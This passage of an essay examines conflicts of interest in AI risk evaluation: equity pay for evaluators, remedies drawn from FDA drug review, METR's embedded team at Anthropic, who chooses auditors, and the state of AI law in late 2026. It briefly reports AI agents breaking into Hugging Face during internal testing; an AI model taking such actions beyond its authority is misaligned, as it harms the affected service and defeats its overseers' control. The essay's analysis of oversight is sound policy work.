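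Neither man's case shows that equity distorts evaluations. Coxon had worked on pretraining, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. The known cases are also a poor sample, because staff who keep quiet to protect their shares don't usually say so.

Some people speak up and stay at their company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably has shares but spoke up anyway. However, agreeing that AI is dangerous in general threatens the share price much less than finding that a particular model can't be sold.

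### Other ways to deal with the stake

Cash pay changes only what an evaluator earns from now on. If she has been at the company for years, most of her financial stake may be in shares she already owns, and she would have to sell those too.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay | New equity | Existing shares |
| Divestment | Existing shares | New equity, unless her pay changes too |
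| Blind trust | Her control over sales | Her exposure until the trustee sells |
| Delayed payout | Worry about a brief fall before a sale | Exposure to lasting falls |
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the stake | The whole stake |

Evaluators would have the smallest conflict of interest if they sold their shares and were paid in cash, but they can't always sell. Anthropic's lock-up still covers most staff holdings, and shares in a private company may have no buyers the company will accept. Even people who leave may be unable to sell. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was locked up, made up a huge share of his net worth and was causing him stress. A company could avoid this problem by buying its evaluators' shares at a fixed price before they start the job.

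In a blind trust, a trustee buys and sells assets for the owner without telling the owner which ones. This works for a politician with a varied portfolio. An evaluator who puts in only Anthropic shares knows what the trust contains, at least until the trustee has had time to sell. If the trustee has to sell everything promptly, the arrangement amounts to divestment.

Delaying the payout by, say, five years would make an evaluator care less about next month's share price and more about a disaster that might follow the release. But if a delayed launch permanently costs the company 2% of its value, her shares will still be worth 2% less in five years. She also can't lose more than her shares are worth, however many people a disaster hurts. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* makes a similar point about companies, for which bankruptcy and the end of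 the world are financially equivalent.

Some participants in the 2024 discussion suggested changing what the payout depends on. An evaluator might get equity that pays only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, or no salary but a large prize if she proves right about a danger. The prize would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid, and anyone short of money would be easy to influence in other ways. It would also replace a bias toward finding models safe with a bias toward finding them dangerous.

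Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. The NIH has published sample wording for consent forms, which discloses that the investigator holds stock and options in the company and may make more money if the study succeeds. A system card could adapt this wording, but readers already know that Anthropic's staff own shares, so a general statement would add almost nothing. A more useful disclosure would give ranges for the value of the shares held by the people who ran the tests, wrote the findings and approved them, and would state whether anyone without a stake had reached the same view. The FDA's rule also requires a description of the steps taken to limit bias, which a system card could include.

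Even a detailed disclosure statement would do less than its medical counterpart. When the FDA sees a large stake, it can order an audit or disregard the data. A customer who reads a system card can respond only by trusting the company less. Readers would also depend on the company to disclose fully each time. Rochon and colleagues found that investigators were most likely to follow good practice in all their trials where an outside body required and enforced it. About 82% of those with signed contracts always had them reviewed by their institution, but only 35% to 43% always met recommended standards such as those for control of the design and access to data. Trial registration fits this pattern less well. Major journals had made it a condition of publication, but only 39% of investigators said all their trials since then were registered.

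### Who counts as an evaluator

The FDA defines a clinical investigator as someone directly involved in treating or evaluating the subjects. At an AI company, that would cover the people who run the tests and perhaps nobody else. The Public Health Service's definition is broader, covering anyone responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, whatever their title. At Anthropic, it would also cover the experts who write the Risk Report, and arguably the two officers who approve it.

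The broader definition fits the problem better. If the company pays only the testers in cash, those two officers still make the final decision on the finding, and one of them, the chief executive, is a co-founder whose stake no salary could replace. A company could instead let people without shares decide the finding and leave the release decision to the executives. The executives might still release a dangerous model, but they would have to overrule a finding they couldn't change.

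Cash pay also doesn't correct beliefs that the whole company shares. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how hiring alone could produce such beliefs. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, so they are right on average. If only those whose estimates are below 8% are willing to join, the staff's average estimate will be 4%. All of them are sincere, and paying them in cash wouldn't change that average.

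In a comment on the essay, an OpenAI employee called this kind of selection "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under stress. The employee doubted that the company keeps people from worrying by hiding information, and guessed that many senior staff are no longer motivated by money. But work that is obviously useful to the company brings promotion and resources, and an evaluator paid in cash may want those as much as anyone. This is one person's impression of one company.

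No AI company is known to have paid its own risk evaluators only in cash. In 2024, job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still offered equity for safety roles. The closest existing arrangements are Anthropic's bar on equity for outside evaluators and its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company.

A company that adopted cash pay could also measure how much equity affects evaluators' judgments, which neither the clinical trials nor the AI cases have shown. It could randomly offer new evaluators either cash or equity of the same value, then have both groups score the same ambiguous test transcripts without conferring. The groups would share an employer, colleagues and much the same beliefs, so a consistent difference in their scores would probably come from the equity. With only a few dozen evaluators, the experiment would miss a small effect. Transcripts from old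 models might not tempt anyone to score leniently, so the company would have to use a model whose release was still undecided and let the scores affect that decision.

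## Outside evaluators and the missing regulator

An AI company that paid all its evaluators in cash would still lack the outside check that the FDA provides for drugs. The closest equivalent is a team of six METR researchers placed inside Anthropic, an arrangement the company announced in October 2026. They can see and publish a great deal, but they can't block a model's release.

### What the FDA can do

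An application to sell a new drug must include data on each patient in the main trials and the case records of patients who died or who dropped out because of a side effect. FDA statisticians can therefore repeat the analysis without relying on the sponsor's choices. If Cassava had sought approval based on its 2020 memory results, a reviewer with the full data would probably have noticed that the benefit disappeared once she included the missing 40% of patients.

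Reviewers can also reopen individual cases. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, examined patient records from a large unblinded trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found about a dozen patients with apparently serious heart problems that the trial hadn't counted. The FDA then required the manufacturer to have outside experts judge the cases again, and in 2013 a team at Duke University reached much the same result as the original trial. Outside review can support a company's results as well as undermine them, and people find it more convincing than the company's own assurance.

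FDA inspectors can, without the sponsor's consent, visit the hospitals where a trial took place and compare the patients' charts with the data the sponsor submitted. In 2007 the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites in the preceding years, but an investigator can't be sure that inspectors won't come.

The FDA can refuse to approve a new drug, and it can also put a trial on hold before it starts. A sponsor must send the agency its plans and then wait 30 days before testing the drug in people.

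Conflict-of-interest rules try to weaken a person's motive for slanting a result. A regulator with these powers makes slanting less useful, because people outside the company make the judgment again themselves and theirs takes precedence. This works whether the cause is shares, ambition, loyalty or sincere over-optimism, even when nobody knows which is at fault, as in the Gelsinger trial.

FDA reviewers need conflict rules too. Those who assess drugs generally can't own shares in drug companies, nor can their spouses or minor children. The industry pays for much of the FDA's drug review, through fees of more than $4 million for each new application with clinical data. But a company that dislikes its reviewer can't take its fee to a more lenient agency in the same country.

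A regulator with independence and the power to refuse can still make a bad decision, even if none of its reviewers own shares in the company. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the more favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab couldn't serve as the main evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was undecided. The agency's own statistical reviewer had also objected. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and a congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close collaboration with the manufacturer, Biogen.

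### METR's team inside Anthropic

Before October, outsiders had spent little time inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first attempt, in which one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March examining how it monitors its AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

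The October arrangement goes much further. Anthropic has given the six METR researchers company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The company has encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. If all six work full-time, they work as many hours in half a week as the March pilot took in total.

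METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. The company can ask for redactions only in named categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that METR can publicly describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

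These limits are narrower than the terms of METR's study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which let the company redact any non-public information. That study overlapped with the October announcement and came out three weeks after it, so its heavy redactions aren't a fair test of the new arrangement. A better test will come when METR wants to publish something embarrassing that involves model architecture, since many technical facts about a model could plausibly count as architecture.

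METR is so far the only evaluator on the top level of a three-level system. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Readers who see that Anthropic used an "outside evaluator" therefore need to know its level. If SecureBio publishes nothing, for example, it could be because it found nothing or because Anthropic refused permission.

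| Function | FDA | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| See the underlying data | By law | By agreement |
| Repeat the company's analysis | Yes | Yes, as far as time and access allow |
| Inspect without the company's consent | Yes | No |
| Publish unfavourable findings | Yes | Yes, apart from limited redactions |
| Stop testing or internal use | Yes, for trials in people | No |
| Refuse a release | Yes | No |
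| Continue if the company objects | Yes | No guarantee |

In some ways METR can see more than the FDA can. FDA reviewers mostly see what a sponsor submits after a trial is over, while METR can watch work in progress and ask staff in person what a result means. It might notice that the company planned a test and quietly dropped it, which would never appear in a system card. This access addresses the selective choice of tests better than any rule about shares could.

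Anthropic also has about 880 employees for each of the six. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up. He welcomed the arrangement but called it a pilot. John Strand, who runs another security firm, was much more enthusiastic and hoped it would become standard. Krell is probably right that six people can't check everything, but the FDA's inspections of 1% of sites suggest that partial checks can be useful, provided the company can't predict or influence where the checkers look.

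Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff. The examiners also have a legal right to be there, and their agency can give the bank orders.

Even bank examiners can struggle to report bad news. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs in 2011, and she concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Whatever happened in her case, people who share an office for years tend to become reluctant to embarrass one another, so METR may want to rotate its staff too.

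The lack of a veto matters most when a finding is correct and the company wants to release the model anyway. METR's researchers could say publicly that they disagreed, which would do Anthropic some harm now that it has public shareholders and a reputation for caution to protect. But publicity works slowly, and a release can happen within days. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht complained that evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release, and worried that people would get used to alarming results that changed nothing.

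Charnock and colleagues suggest steps short of a veto. Under their proposal, a senior employee would answer for the company's response to each report, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt. As embedded assessments mature, concerns left unresolved inside the company would go to a government body. In the United States, that body would still need the legal power to act.

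### METR's own independence

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but according to its *Featured Research* page, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they benefit METR even when it isn't assessing the donor.

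The tokens probably matter less than the access. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy a good deal of computing time, but it can't buy permission to work inside Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on the funding of AI safety groups, argues that METR's financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it", because companies grant access voluntarily and a harsh report could put that access at risk. The essay doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding for this reason.

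METR's record gives some evidence that it hasn't. When METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, it released both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences, so readers could check whether the criticism had weakened between versions. Anthropic gave METR access five months later. A company looking for a pliable evaluator probably wouldn't have chosen METR. Still, METR now has much more access to lose than it had in May.

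The critics' larger complaint is about donors. A few philanthropists pay for much of AI safety research, and some have ties to the companies being evaluated. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices and ranks Anthropic first. The essay notes that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times and reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced grants, but the critics object that nothing would prevent such influence.

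METR has gone further than most to avoid these ties. In an earlier fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation from frontier AI company employees or made at their direction. This is a strict rule, since many Anthropic employees are about to have money to donate.

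METR still has some indirect ties to Anthropic. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic but not an employee, also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations appear on METR's list of supporters. The list also includes pooled funds, whose managers decide where donors' money goes, so if Anthropic staff give to a fund that then supports METR, nobody at Anthropic has directed the gift. METR's list doesn't give amounts, so it is hard to judge how much either route matters. Both are much weaker ties than owning shares, because METR's researchers don't get richer when Anthropic does.

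The donors could also bias evaluators towards finding danger. Many people pay for evaluations because they fear advanced AI, and an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might seem less worth funding. Leicht points out that the same sources fund groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so evaluators can be accused of creating their own market. Each of these two suspicions could apply to a different finding, so they don't cancel out, but they make it hard to infer METR's bias from a list of its donors.

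Apollo Research, another evaluator, instead asks companies to pay a fair market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the result and accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in such a company must stay out of that evaluation. Apollo argues that evaluation should become a normal industry in which people get paid for their work. That would reduce evaluators' dependence on a few donors but make them depend on customers.

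### Who should choose the auditor

Under most current proposals, AI developers would choose and pay the organisations that audit them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives the auditors a financial reason to be lenient. An auditor that wants to keep a developer as a client has this incentive even if it owns no shares in the developer.

Letting a company choose its evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest, and banning evaluators from owning equity would not remove that bias. Suppose ten evaluators each estimate how dangerous a model is, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that knows which evaluator is most lenient and hires that one will get an estimate about 15 points too low on average.

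The best evidence on the question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

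The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Emissions are also much easier to remeasure than a model's ability to help make a weapon. But the experiment is direct evidence that hiring auditors differently can change their findings, which neither the clinical trials nor the AI cases provide.

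Random assignment from a central fund would be harder in AI because very few groups have the necessary skills. If only three evaluators are qualified, choosing one by lot removes most of the company's influence but may give the job to the weakest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* considers funding arrangements that would separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate without burdening taxpayers. Leicht proposes that government institutes or civil society groups commission the evaluations from commercial firms.

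LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so its financial interest favors accuracy rather than bias, but only up to the policy limit. If an insurer covers $10 billion and a disaster costs $200 billion, it bears 5% of the loss and has too little reason to care about the rest. Insurers also normally set prices from long records of past claims, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. Insurance would probably work better for frequent, moderate harms than for the harms that dangerous-capability evaluations look for.

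The FDA's fees suggest that payment by the industry is tolerable when the company can't choose its reviewer. METR is the reverse case, in which the company pays nothing but decides which evaluators get access. If it is possible to change only who pays or who chooses the evaluator, the Gujarat experiment and the arithmetic of choosing among honest evaluators are both reasons to change who chooses.

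### The law in December 2026

No American law yet requires a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a frontier model.

| Measure | Status | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Annual audit of compliance |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Assessment every six months |
| EU AI Act | In force | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
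| Amodei's proposal | Published outline | Regulators could block training, internal use and release |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September, which includes a promise of independent evaluations. A company that breaks the promise faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing away from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

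Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. From 2028, under a clause that Charnock and colleagues quote, they must also retain a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. An auditor could apparently confirm that a company had followed its framework without testing whether its models were dangerous. The word "retain" also suggests that the developer hires the auditor.

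Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. *Key Institutional Considerations* says the state passed it in September 2026, and that it lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. LawAI says the bill failed, and describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. Neither version would require developers to be evaluated. Connecticut has a pilot programme that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations.

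The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Developers would still hire their own assessors, though the assessors would report to federal overseers. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, American AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have called for a bill. The White House may well resist.

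The European Commission is the closest thing to the missing regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

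These powers match several of the FDA's, but a developer can put a model on the European market without waiting for approval, and the Commission has to find any problem afterwards. The powers also chiefly concern models on that market, not ones that a company in California does not release. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to an earlier check, in which qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

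Amodei's proposal of 30 November would give an American regulator powers closer to the FDA's. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and regulators could block commercial release, internal training or internal deployment if they judged the risk unacceptable. Mathur reports that companies would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The closest medical equivalent is the FDA's power to put a trial on hold before the first patient gets the drug. According to InfoCom, states could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied.

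Much would depend on how severe a risk had to be before a regulator could block a model. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill from the company that would have allowed a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody can estimate the damage from a hypothetical cyberattack closely enough to tell $800 million from $1.2 billion. If the regulator had to prove that a model was over the threshold, unclear evidence would favour release.

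Anthropic already does some of what the proposal would require, so complying might cost it less than it costs its competitors. That is a reason to check the proposal for provisions that happen to suit the company, but not to reject compulsory testing. Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

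The rules on evaluators' own finances are patchier than those on medical reviewers. Experts whom the EU appoints to evaluate models must be independent of AI providers, and members of the scientific panel that advises the Commission must publish a declaration of interests. US government evaluators fall under the general federal ban on taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. Private evaluators mostly work under contracts and in-house rules. For example, Anthropic does not count anyone with equity in the company as independent, and Apollo has a rule on recusal. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

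### Testing a released model without permission

Outsiders can usually check claims about a released AI model more easily than claims about a drug. Anyone with an account can question the model and start checking the same day, while the patient-level data from a drug trial often stay with the sponsor and the regulator. A trial published in 2001 reported that the antidepressant paroxetine worked in adolescents. Independent researchers eventually got access to the underlying data, and in 2015 they published a reanalysis in which the drug was no better than a placebo and caused more harm.

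Outside testing helps most with claims that a model can't do something dangerous, which are the claims a conflict of interest is most likely to distort. A single demonstration can refute such a claim, and outsiders can make far more attempts than the company's testers. If a dangerous capability shows up in 1% of independent attempts, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, while a thousand will almost certainly find it. Evaluators who know that outsiders will test their claims have a reason to be careful beforehand, whether or not they hold equity in the company.

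The same arithmetic applies to attackers, though, who don't publish what they find. If a drug doesn't work, a correction after launch still spares later patients. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, learning this from the public after release is a poor substitute for a good test beforehand. The developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that determine how it works) people have already downloaded.

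Outsiders also don't get the model the company tested. A commercial release comes with safeguards that block dangerous requests, so a failed attempt may show only that the safeguards work. Most people can't check Astra's Critical rating because OpenAI limits the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group. A researcher who keeps asking for weapons instructions may lose her account. Models with downloadable weights are easier to test properly, because outsiders can remove the safeguards and retrain the model to bring out its best performance.

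METR's research page lists 22 risk assessments and evaluations up to September 2026, and marks only three as having had no company involvement. All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release their weights. METR worked with the developer every time it evaluated a leading American model, presumably because it learned more that way, even though it could have bought access to most of these models after release.

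Frequent model releases weaken retesting further. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that a finding apply only to the version the evaluator examined, and that a new version get a new review. OpenAI replaced its flagship model within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A careful outside study of the old model could easily have come out after most customers had stopped using it.

Many of the disputed judgments in AI concern unreleased models or a company's internal operations. Nobody with an ordinary account can check how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up or whether OpenAI's internal monitoring works. METR warned in a January 2025 post that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic,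 Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only because all four companies agreed to take part. An American evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.
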